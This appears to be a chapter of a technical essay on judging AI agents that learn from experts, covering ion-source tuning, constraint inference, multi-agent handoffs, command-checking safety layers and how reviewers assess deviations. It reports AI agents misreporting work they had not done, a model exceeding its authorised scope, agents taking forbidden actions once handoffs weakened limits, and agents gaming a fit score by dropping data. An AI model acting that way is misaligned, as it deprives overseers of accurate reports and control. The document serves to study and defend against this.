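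*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured how the AI Clinician's recommended doses affected what clinicians prescribed in 24 patient scenarios, so it could not measure the doses' effect on patients.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. They judged the recommendations better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so they were evidently often right to depart from the system's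 advice.

Neither experiment treated real patients, so we still can't tell from them whether anyone would live longer on the AI Clinician's doses.

### An instrument that does not repeat itself

Even when an expert did take an action, the recorded result may be a poor guide to what the action does. *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ion sources at EXL-50U, a fusion experiment in China. An ion source produces charged particles, which the machine accelerates, neutralises and fires into the fusion fuel to heat it. Before regular use, operators tune the source by firing a short pulse, or "shot", inspecting the electrical signals, and changing the settings for the next shot. Tuning a large source may take weeks or months.

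The operators adjust five settings: three voltages that control the discharge and acceleration, a fourth that suppresses stray electrons, and the gas flow. On three consecutive shots with all five settings unchanged, the current was 41.54, 0.00 and 33.65 amperes. The condition of the electrodes and the vacuum changes from shot to shot, and nobody can measure it directly.

Experts sorted 455 past shots into six classes, such as full breakdown or a long pulse with high current. Among 433 pairs of shots from the same machine with identical settings and the same planned pulse length, 44.1% fell into different classes. The settings do matter, since two shots drawn at random from the whole collection would fall into different classes about 82% of the time. But if an agent copied an operator's settings exactly, the shot's success or failure alone would be little evidence for or against the agent.

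Shi and colleagues built an agent that takes this history into account. Ordinary signal-processing code measures the current, pulse length and breakdowns. A language model receives these measurements, a picture of the current, the last ten shots, and up to five relevant items from manuals, past cases and expert rules. The model then proposes the next five settings, and a separate program rejects any proposal outside the permitted limits.

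### Agreement in replay

Shi and colleagues tested the agent by replaying the 455 shots in order. At each shot, the agent made its next proposal using only earlier information. The researchers then checked, for each setting, whether the agent and the operator had both raised it, lowered it or left it alone. The table gives the average agreement over the five settings.

| Model | Current shot only | With retrieved context | With earlier operator feedback too |
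|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 55.8% | 78.2% | 86.0% |
| MiniMax3 | 57.7% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58.2% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 52.4% | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Retrieved context (recent shots and items from the knowledge base) raised agreement by 22.4 to 42.7 percentage points. Agreement was between 26.5% and 42.6% with only a picture of the signals, and replacing the picture with measurements raised it for every model.

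The gain from context shows that the history contains information about what operators do next, but not that the agent understands why they do it. Operators mostly raised settings in steps or held them, and the retrieved context includes their recent settings, so the gain may be another case of the copycat problem. The rule "repeat the last change" would be a useful baseline, but Shi and colleagues don't report how often it would match what operators did.

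Agreement with the operator also doesn't show that the direction of a change was right. An operator may have raised a voltage too early, and an agent that kept it steady would score lower despite making the better decision. The comparison ignores the size of the change, so a proposal to raise the acceleration voltage by 5 kilovolts counts as agreeing with an operator who raised it by 1. After every proposal, the replay returns to what the operator actually did, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes.

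### The supervised runs

Shi and colleagues then let the agent tune real ion sources. An operator watched and could take over but did not approve each shot. Of the 409 shots on five sources, 355 produced a beam. For four of the sources, the researchers compared the agent's shots with earlier ones that operators had tuned by hand.

| Ion source | By hand | Agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
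| Source 1 | 377 of 436 (86.5%) | 53 of 64 (82.8%) | −3.7 |
| Source 2 | 337 of 419 (80.4%) | 69 of 83 (83.1%) | +2.7 |
| Source 3 | 361 of 419 (86.2%) | 91 of 103 (88.3%) | +2.2 |
| Source 4 | 346 of 421 (82.2%) | 97 of 110 (88.2%) | +6.0 |
| All four | 1,421 of 1,695 (83.8%) | 310 of 360 (86.1%) | +2.3 |

If every shot were independent, the standard error of the overall difference would be

√(0.861 × 0.139/360 + 0.838 × 0.162/1,695) ≈ 0.020

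The 95% interval is then 2.3 ± 4.0 points, or about −1.7 to 6.3, so the agent could be slightly worse than the operators or clearly better.

The shots are not independent, though. A contaminated electrode can spoil several in a row. In the study, pairs of similar shots disagreed more often when they were further apart in time, which suggests that the source's condition carries over from one shot to the next. If shots come in runs of ten and the correlation between outcomes within a run is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval widens to about −4.4 to 8.9.

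An interval doesn't correct for the other differences between the two groups, whose shots came from different periods and had different objectives. If the operators were pushing a source towards higher power while the agent was running it at a less demanding level, the agent would produce a beam more often without being any better at tuning. A shot also counts as a "success" here if it produced a beam, whether or not it met its target.

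Three tuning experiments on another source better show progress towards a target. In each, the current rose substantially, in one case from 10.9 to 28.6 amperes. Two ended with a shot that produced no usable beam, and the third ended with a pulse of 82 milliseconds, whereas most earlier pulses had lasted between 250 and 300 milliseconds. Shi and colleagues regard these last shots as a normal stage of conditioning a source at high power. They might equally mean that the agent raised the settings too fast, and finding out would require continuing the experiments.

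I would accept the runs as evidence that the agent can do this job under supervision without failing noticeably more often than operators do. It is harder to judge how much the agent contributed to the results, because the paper doesn't report how often people intervened.

### Getting the missing evidence

A simulator can predict the result of an action that nobody took. Radiotherapy software routinely calculates the dose from a plan that no planner has made. The simulator has to be reliable for the agent's actions as well as the expert's, and Shi and colleagues say that no validated simulator exists for their ion sources. In sepsis, researchers have had to learn one from the same incomplete records. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes that clinicians review the course such a model predicts for individual patients under the new policy. If they spot a recovery that no real patient would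 make, they have good reason to distrust the model, but a plausible prediction can still be wrong.

In shadow running, the agent receives live cases and records what it would do while the expert does the work. This reveals missing inputs, software faults, forbidden proposals, and the kinds of cases on which the agent and expert disagree. The expert should decide before seeing the agent's proposal. Shadow running is safe because nobody carries out the agent's proposals, but this also limits what it can reveal. Each new situation follows from the expert's last action, so shadow running can't show how the agent's errors might compound in real use.

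Experts can review the disagreements that shadow running finds. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, a study of 20 patients, endocrinologists found about 70% of an agent's treatment plans acceptable at first review. This kind of review is good at catching obviously dangerous proposals but worse at recognising improvements, because a better dose that no doctor would have chosen also looks wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that doctors treating sepsis have no agreed right answer they could use to tell dangerous proposals from improvements. Reviews would be more informative if reviewers judged the expert's and the agent's choices without knowing which was which, and predicted the outcome of each.

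Only a trial can show what the untried action would have led to. A supervised trial can be small if it focuses on disagreements where the expert considers both actions acceptable, and chooses between them at random. For the ion sources, operators could draw lots to decide whether the expert or the agent tunes the next block of shots, keeping the source and target the same. Blocks would be better than single shots because each shot affects the condition of the source for the next one.

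Small trials are much better at detecting large harms than modest gains. With success rates like those above, the researchers would need about 3,900 independent shots from the agent and as many from the operators to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 points. At three to five minutes a shot, that is roughly 390 to 650 hours of firing. If the agent's true success rate were 64%, 20 points below the operators', about 75 shots each would be enough.

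## Limits the expert keeps without saying so

A trial compares an agent with an expert on the results people chose to measure. Experts avoid some actions that would improve those results, and they rarely mention this because they never consider those actions. An agent that copies an expert usually picks up this restraint without anyone noticing. An agent that pursues the purpose of each step may do things the expert would avoid, which is the main hazard of teaching purposes instead of actions.

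### The analyst who never drops a point

Suppose an analyst fits curves to measurements and never discards a point just because it lies far from the curve. She would consider that cheating, but nobody has asked her and she has never thought to say so. In one data set of 100 points, 95 each add 1 to the misfit χ² and the other five each add 20, for a total of 195. Deleting those five would reduce χ² to 95.

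A clone of this analyst will almost never delete data points, because deletion appears nowhere in her logs. An agent told to get a good fit may find that deleting five points halves the misfit. The agent would then score better on χ², even though those points could be the only sign that the curve has the wrong shape.

The limit is also hard to state. The analyst won't use a point's position as a reason to delete it, but "never delete data" would be the wrong rule, because she would remove a reading taken while the detector was unplugged, even if it lay on the curve. Two analysts could delete the same point for different reasons, with only one of them breaking the limit.

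Formally, the expert looks for the trajectory ξ that will

maximise R(ξ) subject to c(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step

where R is the total reward and c is positive for any action that breaks the limit. An agent that has learned R but not c is solving a different problem. Cloning is only a partial protection, since in unfamiliar situations a language model may fall back on habits from its earlier training, and dropping outliers could easily be one of them.

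### Inferring a limit from what experts avoid

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover c, the limit an expert respects while pursuing a reward, from the expert's behaviour. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it takes the reward as known, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains. If an option would have earned more reward and the expert never took it, the option was probably off limits.

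Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They start with a model of the task that lacks the unknown limit, and assume the expert follows each trajectory with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the trajectory's total reward. Adding a limit rules out some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more likely, so they choose the limit that rules out the trajectories with the highest total probability without ruling out anything the expert did.

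For the analyst, suppose that keeping all the points is worth 1 and deleting the awkward ones is worth 3. If she had no limit, the chance that she would keep them is

e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12

and the chance that she would keep them in ten cases out of ten is less than one in a billion. If she has a rule against deletion, it is 1. But if deletion were worth −2, she would keep the points about 95% of the time without any rule, so ten such cases would be almost no evidence of one.

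The method can therefore find only limits on actions the expert would otherwise want to take. In a test on a grid of 81 squares, it missed a ban on one diagonal move because agents would hardly ever have used that move anyway. Missing such a ban may be harmless until somebody gives the agent a different goal.

Taken to its extreme, the calculation would forbid everything the expert had not done. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one limit at a time and stop when the next would barely improve the match with the expert's behaviour. They first learned the reward from people crossing an empty space, then tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle in the same space. The method found the obstacle but also marked three free squares as off limits. In the grid test, false limits were more common with fewer demonstrations. The method also works only if the expert never breaks the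 limit, so if the analyst deleted an awkward point even once, it could not learn her rule.

### When nobody forbade the option

Scobee and Sastry treat prohibited and impossible actions alike. In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 km/h, and a weak engine keeps its acceleration below 4 m/s². Treating the two limits alike is fine for predicting what this car will do, but an agent with a better engine needs to distinguish them, because it should still obey the speed limit but has no reason to stay below the old acceleration limit.

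An expert may similarly have avoided a fitting option because the old software lacked it, or because they had never heard of it. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a tempting option is forbidden, a 30% chance that the expert didn't know about it or couldn't use it, and a 50% chance that the expert was free to use it. A long record in which the expert never takes the option rules out only the last possibility. The chance that it is forbidden rises to

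0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%

and stays there no matter how many more cases the developer collects.

Current methods still depend on the same inference. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the expert's records to learn how actions change the situation. The method makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the results. If a changed sequence scores higher than the original, the method labels that sequence as breaking the limit. The paper proves that this is correct if the simulation is accurate and the expert did as well as the limit permits, because such an expert would have chosen the higher-scoring sequence if it were allowed.

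In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, which also needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.43. For each method, the researchers marked the 15% of the map that it rated most dangerous, so the test was better at measuring a region's location than its size. A planner that used the new method's maps still spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden areas. Some of this came from clipping corners, since the planner spent up to 6% of its steps in forbidden areas even with the true map.

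Human experts would struggle to meet the proof's condition. Simple models of judges have outperformed the judges, so experts do miss improvements. The method would treat each missed improvement as prohibited, and an agent that applied the method strictly could never do better than its expert. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the condition to hold exactly, and use the inference as a guide.

They also assume a known reward, so the ambiguity of rewards is a problem here too. An analyst who cared about something other than the fit might keep every point without having a rule against dropping any. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by grouping experts by preference and looking for limits they all share. This should help separate a rule from one person's taste, but colleagues who trained together may share a limit only because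 none of them knows about the other option.

Asking the expert about an inferred limit is therefore more useful than making it a rule for the agent. The analyst who never deletes points, even when it would help, could say in a few seconds whether that is deliberate.

### Limits that weaken in a handoff

Even a limit that somebody has stated may not reach the agent that acts. Developers often divide work among several agents, each of which reads a summary or plan from the one before. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,296 of these handoffs in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using six model configurations and invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document.

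Each task had an unresolved problem, such as a missing security approval, that ruled out certain actions. One agent reviewed the full record, and the study includes only cases in which that agent spotted the problem. A model then wrote a handoff, and another agent chose an action from a list. This agent could see the handoff and the goal but not the full policy.

The researchers varied how the handoff treated the problem. They counted a limit as weakened if, for example, the handoff turned it into a caveat or left out what the next agent needed to apply it. The table shows the control groups and the main variations.

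| What the handoff did | Handoffs | Limit weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the limit directly (four control groups) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Emphasised a deadline | 120 | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Suggested that everyone agreed | 120 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
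| Summarised the work over several stages | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept the set structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted the limit into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |

Agents often still mentioned the limit after it had stopped constraining them. In one example, an agent noted in its handoff that approval was missing but called it a formality. The next agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

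Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, with two versions of the final agent. The agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. That rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four facts: that the action must wait, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime.

A separate test with newly written handoffs suggests that the instruction to stop matters most. Adding only that instruction reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only a statement of what was missing left it at 73.4%. A developer who writes down an expert's limit should therefore write "do not send this until security approves it" instead of "security approval is missing".

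The rates of forbidden action depend heavily on the setup. The final agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so it was almost certain to take a forbidden action once a requirement became a caveat. Several of the variations also applied deliberate pressure. The study is better evidence that rewording can disable a limit than of how often this happens in real offices.

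A reviewer had also identified each of these limits before the handoff, which is not true of the analyst's rule. If that rule never enters the notes, even a perfect handoff cannot pass it on.

### Refusing commands outside the agent

A developer can also enforce a limit with separate software that checks every command. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, did this at a working test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a chamber. Their agents could change the plant's settings only through a safety layer, which checked in order:

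1. whether the run allowed changes to that setting
2. whether the value was within its permitted range
3. whether a person had changed the plant recently
4. whether the change respected limits on its size, on the total change so far, and on the time between changes

If a command passed, the layer wrote the new value, read it back and logged it. It also logged every refusal.

In 14 live runs, the agents had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it. Each run allowed changes to only one setting. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setting they could change or what its limits were, so the agents had to learn both from refusals. The agents brought the temperature or dew point into the target band in 12 runs.

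The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setting, not allowed in that run | 11 |
| Drying-rotor setting, not allowed in that run | 3 |
| Fan setting, not allowed in that run | 1 |
| Total change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

The 11 requests to change the chilled water were consistent with the advice in the plant's own written knowledge, which is to adjust the chilled water together with the supply-air temperature. The total alone could therefore make the agents look more reckless than they were. They knew what usually works at the plant but not what they had permission to do that night. Better knowledge of a plant may even increase such requests, because the agent knows more ways to reach its goal.

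The goal may explain some of the other refusals. In the temperature task, the goal was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Each degree on the supply-air setting warms the chamber by about 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so reaching the goal takes a change of 3 to 4 degrees. The layer allowed 3 in total. The target band began at 0.3 °C, so an agent could succeed within the limit, but one that aimed for the full 0.6 would probably reach it. In one run, the agent kept requesting further changes after reaching the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

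The layer's log was also valuable because the agent's own reports could not be relied on to show whether it had stayed within its limits. In at least four runs, the agent reported changes it had not made. In one of them, it issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, and claimed to have read back the values for four of them.

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, also put a checking program between a language model and a simulated chemical plant, but told the model the operating limits in advance. Over 39 episodes with the main model, the program rejected only three proposals. When Alhazmi removed the checks, the plant still stayed within its hard limits every time. The two studies differ in many ways, but agents probably violate fewer limits when they are told the limits in advance.

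However, checking commands one at a time does not prevent every failure. Three of the 156 episodes across all the models ended in an emergency shutdown, and in each one the program had accepted every action the model carried out. A limit on total change, like the one at the air plant, prevents one version of this problem, in which many small steps add up to a large change.

An outside check also covers only the limits someone has written into it. Once the analyst had explained her rule, a developer could enforce much of it by counting the data points before and after each fit and blocking any deletion without a recorded reason. Deciding whether the reason was good would still take judgement.

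### Hard limits and discretion

The case for a hard limit is strongest when a mistake would be serious and the agent might reason its way into it, because a limit in separate software doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning for example that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

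In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its authorised scope and misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance that persistence against staying in scope. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the regression, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

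The case for discretion is that people write rules for the situations they expect. Experts sometimes break a written rule because following it would defeat its purpose, as when a technician ignores an alarm limit after confirming that the sensor is broken. An agent that can't do this will sometimes fail where the expert would succeed. AgentBuild's agent may have had good scientific grounds for freeing quantities that its protocol did not allow it to free. At the air plant, an experienced operator who was free to choose might well have adjusted the chilled water too.

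An expert who breaks a rule usually knows things that are missing from the agent's input, and is held responsible for the decision. An agent may also repeat the same exception in hundreds of cases before anyone reviews it.

The usual compromise is for the agent to ask first. Suppose it thinks that crossing a limit is right with probability *p*. Crossing gains *g* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, and asking costs *c* in delay and the expert's time. If the expert always answers correctly, the expected values are

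cross: pg − (1 − p)L    ask: pg − c    refuse: 0

With p = 0.9, g = 10, L = 50 and c = 1, crossing is worth 4 and asking is worth 8. If the mistake were easy to undo, so that L was only 5, crossing would be worth 8.5, so asking would waste the expert's time. An agent should therefore ask before deleting the only copy of some data, but probably not before trying another polynomial on a fit it can reload.

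This calculation relies on the expert reading the question. An expert who approves every request adds a delay without preventing anything, and frequent requests make such automatic approval more likely. In the handoff study, a prompt that required the agent to request human approval eliminated forbidden actions, but the study measured only whether the agent asked, and nobody had to answer.

The agent must also recognize when to ask, which is difficult when the limit is unstated. One practical approach is for it to ask about any type of action that would improve the score but never appears in the expert's record. Inverse constraint learning uses the same evidence to infer a prohibition, but here it only prompts a question. If the analyst's agent asked whether it could drop the five awkward points, she would say no and probably explain why, and the developer would then have her rule in writing.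 If it asked about a fitting option she had never heard of, she might tell it to go ahead.

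## Deciding what a deviation means

If an agent asked the expert about every unfamiliar choice, it would use up the time it was supposed to save. A reviewer therefore sees most deviations as entries in a log. For each one, the reviewer has to decide whether to accept it, investigate it, ask the expert, or stop the agent.

There is no established standard for this decision. The procedure below combines tests from several fields, and it is untested as a whole.

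### Six questions

Policy autonomy is the freedom to choose how to achieve a step's purpose, within stated limits. A developer who gives an agent this freedom should expect deviations from the expert's actions, many of them legitimate. A deviation is an unreliable divergence if it breaks a limit, fails to achieve the step's purpose, or worked this time but may well not work again. A reviewer can check for these faults in that order.

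| Question | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break a limit? | Stop it and undo the step if possible | Continue | Ask the expert before the agent goes on |
| Did the step achieve its purpose? | Continue | Reject the step and investigate | Ask the expert what the step was for |
| Is the result within the agreed margin of the expert's? | Continue | Investigate, because either of them may be wrong | Compare more cases |
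| Does the success repeat? | Continue | Investigate what varies | Run it again |
| Does the choice change sensibly when the situation changes? | Continue | Investigate, looking for a misleading cue | Try altered cases |
| Does the situation resemble those in the expert's record? | Accept, but ask once if the expert always chose otherwise | Ask the expert and add the answer to the record | Ask the expert |

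The reviewer first checks whether the agent broke a limit, because a good result doesn't excuse a breach and often doesn't reveal one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that two runs can end with the same output even though one bypassed a security policy or skipped a user confirmation. The reviewer has to look for this in the log. One confirmed breach is enough to stop an agent, even though it takes many clean runs to justify trusting it.

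The question about purpose needs a measurement tied to that purpose. Wu and Sun's AutoXRD has a precise version of this for its structured steps:

accept = H × M × [U(new) > U(old)]

H is 1 if the step was allowed and the new fit passes the physical and statistical checks. M is 1 if all the agent's predictions for the step came true. The bracket is 1 if an overall score, U, improved. AutoXRD rejects the step if any of the three is 0. H allows a relative rise of up to 2% in Rwp, so a step that corrects the peak positions can take Rwp from 7.00% to 7.14% and still pass that check. AutoXRD also keeps the rejected steps and the reasons for rejecting them, which an expert's log usually lacks.

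The questions about limits, purpose and margin help a reviewer judge work the agent has already done, while the others help decide whether to let it make the same choice again. A reviewer who needs only one result, and can verify it, may not have to answer the second group.

The last question is needed because passing the others doesn't explain why an expert with hundreds of similar cases never made the agent's choice. The expert may have an unstated reason. In an unfamiliar situation, the record has no similar cases to hint at such a reason. Li and colleagues concede that Rongzai still lacks the specialised knowledge to handle every aspect of refinement reliably. They suggest extending its written knowledge to more situations or training that knowledge into the model. An expert's answers about unfamiliar cases would be good material for either.

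Nobody could ask all six questions about every deviation. Software can check stated limits at every step, and reviewers can ask the remaining questions only at steps where the choice affects the result and at a random sample of other steps.

### Four constructed cases

The following refinements are constructed examples, and their numbers are invented.

*The agent models the background differently but finds the same structure.* In the log, the crystallographer fits the background with a six-term polynomial, but the agent draws a line through 14 points between the peaks. No protocol prescribes a method, and a plot shows that the agent's line follows the baseline. The unit cell's edge is 5.4310 ångströms in the crystallographer's result and 5.4312 in the agent's, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.0002. The difference is one standard uncertainty, and the usual limit is two. The atomic positions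 also agree, and five more runs give the same answer.

The reviewer then tries a crowded pattern. If the agent joins points there without re-estimating them, some will lie on overlapping peaks, mostly at high angles. The background will then be too high and the peaks will seem too weak, so the fit will overestimate the atoms' thermal motion. The reviewer should accept the agent's method for simple patterns and investigate before allowing it on crowded ones.

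An agent can use the same settings as the expert and still get an unstable result. Suppose a crystallographer let the fit adjust two terms for peak width, one for the size of the grains and one for the strain inside them. The agent does the same, so comparing their settings reveals no problem. However, the crystallographer had a four-hour scan and the agent has a ten-minute one. Small grains and strain both widen the peaks, and they differ mainly in how the widening grows with angle, which is hard to see in the noisier ten-minute pattern.

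The reviewer splits the agent's measurement into two halves and refines each. One gives a grain size of 45 nanometres and the other 110, and the software reports an uncertainty of 8 for both. The gap of 65 is nearly six times its expected uncertainty, √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11. The two fits probably ended at different combinations of size and strain, which the reported uncertainties don't account for. The reviewer should repeat the fits with the strain term fixed, and ask the crystallographer whether fixing it is reasonable for this sample. A crystallographer with the short scan would probably have freed only one of the terms, so the agent was wrong to follow the log in freeing both.

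*A better fit with impossible values.* The agent frees the thermal motion of one atom together with its occupancy, the fraction of such sites in the crystal that contain the atom. Rwp falls from 7.0% to 6.2%, but the occupancy is now 1.30 ± 0.03 and the mean square displacement is −0.012 ± 0.002 square ångströms. Both values are impossible, because occupancy can't exceed 1 and a mean square can't be negative. The reviewer should stop the refinement and return to the previous fit. AutoXRD would have blocked this step because it does not allow an agent to free these two quantities together.

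A displacement of −0.001 ± 0.002 would not be alarming, because its uncertainty makes it compatible with a small positive value. The impossible occupancy may mean that the site contains a heavier element than the model assumes. A heavier element scatters X-rays more strongly, and the software can reproduce this by overfilling the site. The agent must not keep the impossible value, but it should report it to the expert.

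*A better fit with less data.* The agent excludes three short regions, 4% of the points, and Rwp falls from 8.4% to 5.9%. Because these figures cover different data, the reviewer should first calculate both models' Rwp over the same points. The agent's model scores 8.5% over the full pattern, compared with 8.4% for the previous model, and both score 5.9% over the reduced pattern. The agent's structure is therefore no better. The whole improvement came from removing the points that fitted worst, which contained about half of the misfit as measured by χ².

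Crystallographers sometimes exclude regions of the data, for example where the sample holder produces a peak, so the reviewer should stop the agent, restore the data and ask the expert whether anything went wrong at those angles. If nothing did, the next possibility to check is that the agent removed peaks from an impurity.

### Judging a single action

Reviewers can't always tell whether a single unusual action was good. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (Gan, 2026) trained a small language model on household tasks in a text game, such as heating a cup and putting it on a table. The demonstrations came from a larger model, and each action was labeled with the current stage (locating, processing or delivering the object). When the trained model acted, it scored every pairing of a stage with a permitted action and chose the highest-scoring pair.

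Gan then changed the scoring rule to count only the words of the action, which altered the chosen action in 86 of 648 decisions. In a blinded review of 36 of these changes, 11 were judged helpful, 6 harmful and 19 undetermined. If helpful and harmful changes were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time.

The changes came from altering the model's own scoring rule, so these figures are not estimates of how often departures from a human expert are harmful. They do suggest that reviewers should be able to choose "undetermined" as a verdict. More than half of the changes received it, even though the game's goals were simple and explicit, and a reviewer limited to "right" and "wrong" would have had to guess on those changes.

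Agreement with an expert's next action was also a poor guide to success. Gan trained another version of the model on the same actions but with the stage labels shuffled. Given the same histories, the shuffled version matched a rule-based expert's next action 49.1% of the time, and the version with correct labels matched it 48.4% of the time. Acting on their own, the shuffled version completed 31.0% of 116 tasks and the other completed 55.2%. As in the ion-source replay, comparing single actions left out the consequences of earlier choices.

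### Goal, plan and action

Looking at an action in the context of the whole run makes it easier to judge. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which divides the assessment of a run into seven measures:

- Goal fulfilment: whether the agent did what the user wanted.
- Plan quality: whether the plan was a good route to the goal.
- Tool selection: whether the agent picked a suitable tool for each part.
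- Plan adherence: whether its actions followed the plan.
- Tool calling: whether it used valid inputs and read the outputs correctly.
- Logical consistency: whether each step followed from the instructions and earlier results.
- Execution efficiency: whether it avoided redundant work.

Separating the measures helps a reviewer find the fault, because an agent may follow a bad plan faithfully or reach the goal by a roundabout route. None of the measures requires comparison with an expert's run, so an agent need not lose marks for a valid approach that differs from the expert's.

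Jia and colleagues used a separate language-model judge for each measure. They tested six of these judges on 59 runs by research agents, in which people had marked 281 errors. Together, the six judges found 95% of the errors, while a single general judge found at most 55%. The separate judges also raised false alarms. Only 52% of the errors flagged by the plan-adherence judge matched ones that people had marked, although Jia and colleagues say that some of the rest were real errors the annotators had missed.

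Finding an error is easier than scoring a run as a person would. The table shows the share of test runs that the judge and the human scored the same on a three-point scale. It also shows how consistent the judge's own scores were over five repeats, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Measure | Agreement with the human score | Consistency with itself |
|---|---|---|
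| Logical consistency | 88.1% | 0.73 |
| Tool selection | 86.8% | 0.91 |
| Plan adherence | 86.4% | 0.83 |
| Tool calling | 72.5% | 0.88 |
| Plan quality | 69.5% | 0.63 |
| Execution efficiency | 35.6% | 0.93 |

The average agreement was 73.1%. On 17 runs of a commercial data-analysis agent, two of the judges averaged 82.3%. The efficiency judge was the most consistent but agreed least with people. Jia and colleagues suspect the low agreement was partly because it marked runs down for faults unrelated to efficiency. Getting the same verdict again from an automated judge therefore doesn't show that the verdict is right.

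A laboratory could use such judges to find runs that a crystallographer should review, after comparing each judge's assessments with people's on the laboratory's own work. Judges given only the stated goal will miss breaches of unwritten rules, such as the analyst's rule against deleting awkward points.

### Changing the situation

A single run often leaves open what the agent was aiming at. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, address this by working out what the agent would do in similar situations. They use "intention" narrowly, for the state of the world that an agent plans towards. Let P be the probability that an event follows from the agent's policy, and let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy could produce. Then

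intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

For example, suppose a car's policy gives a 70% chance of a collision, where other policies could have produced anything from 10% to 80%. The quotient is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so the car behaved almost as if it were trying to collide. The scope is 0.7, so it could have made a collision much less likely. On sheet ice, the range might be only 80% to 90%. A high quotient would then mean little because the car would have hardly any control over whether it collided.

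In their simulated example, a car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck had blocked its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was 0.18, well below the 0.5 they required for a conclusion. So they varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the average scope reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which they counted as evidence of intent. When they compared three driving policies, the quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The policy with a quotient of 0.53 remained unresolved after 100 scenarios.

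The method requires a correct model of the surroundings, and it does not show what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim only that it provides incomplete evidence of intention. A car designed to drive fast and ignore pedestrians would presumably also get a high quotient, even if it did not aim to hit them.

A reviewer in a laboratory can seldom calculate these probabilities but can still vary the situation. To find out why the agent excluded data, the reviewer could prepare four versions of the pattern, changing whether the logbook records a fault at those angles and whether the region fits badly. An agent that excludes data for good cause should behave like this:

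| | Region fits badly | Region fits well |
|---|---|---|
| Logbook records a fault | Exclude | Exclude |
| Logbook records no fault | Keep | Keep |

An agent trying to lower Rwp will instead exclude the badly fitting region whatever the logbook contains. The four versions should otherwise be as similar as possible, and the agent should attempt each several times because single runs could differ by chance.

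### The agent's stated reason

The reviewer could also ask the agent why it excluded the data, or read the reasoning it wrote at the time. This is useful evidence, but a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice even when that reason didn't lead to the choice.

Suppose that half of an agent's deviations at some step are sound. It offers a convincing explanation for 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the others. Among the convincingly explained deviations, the sound share is

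0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

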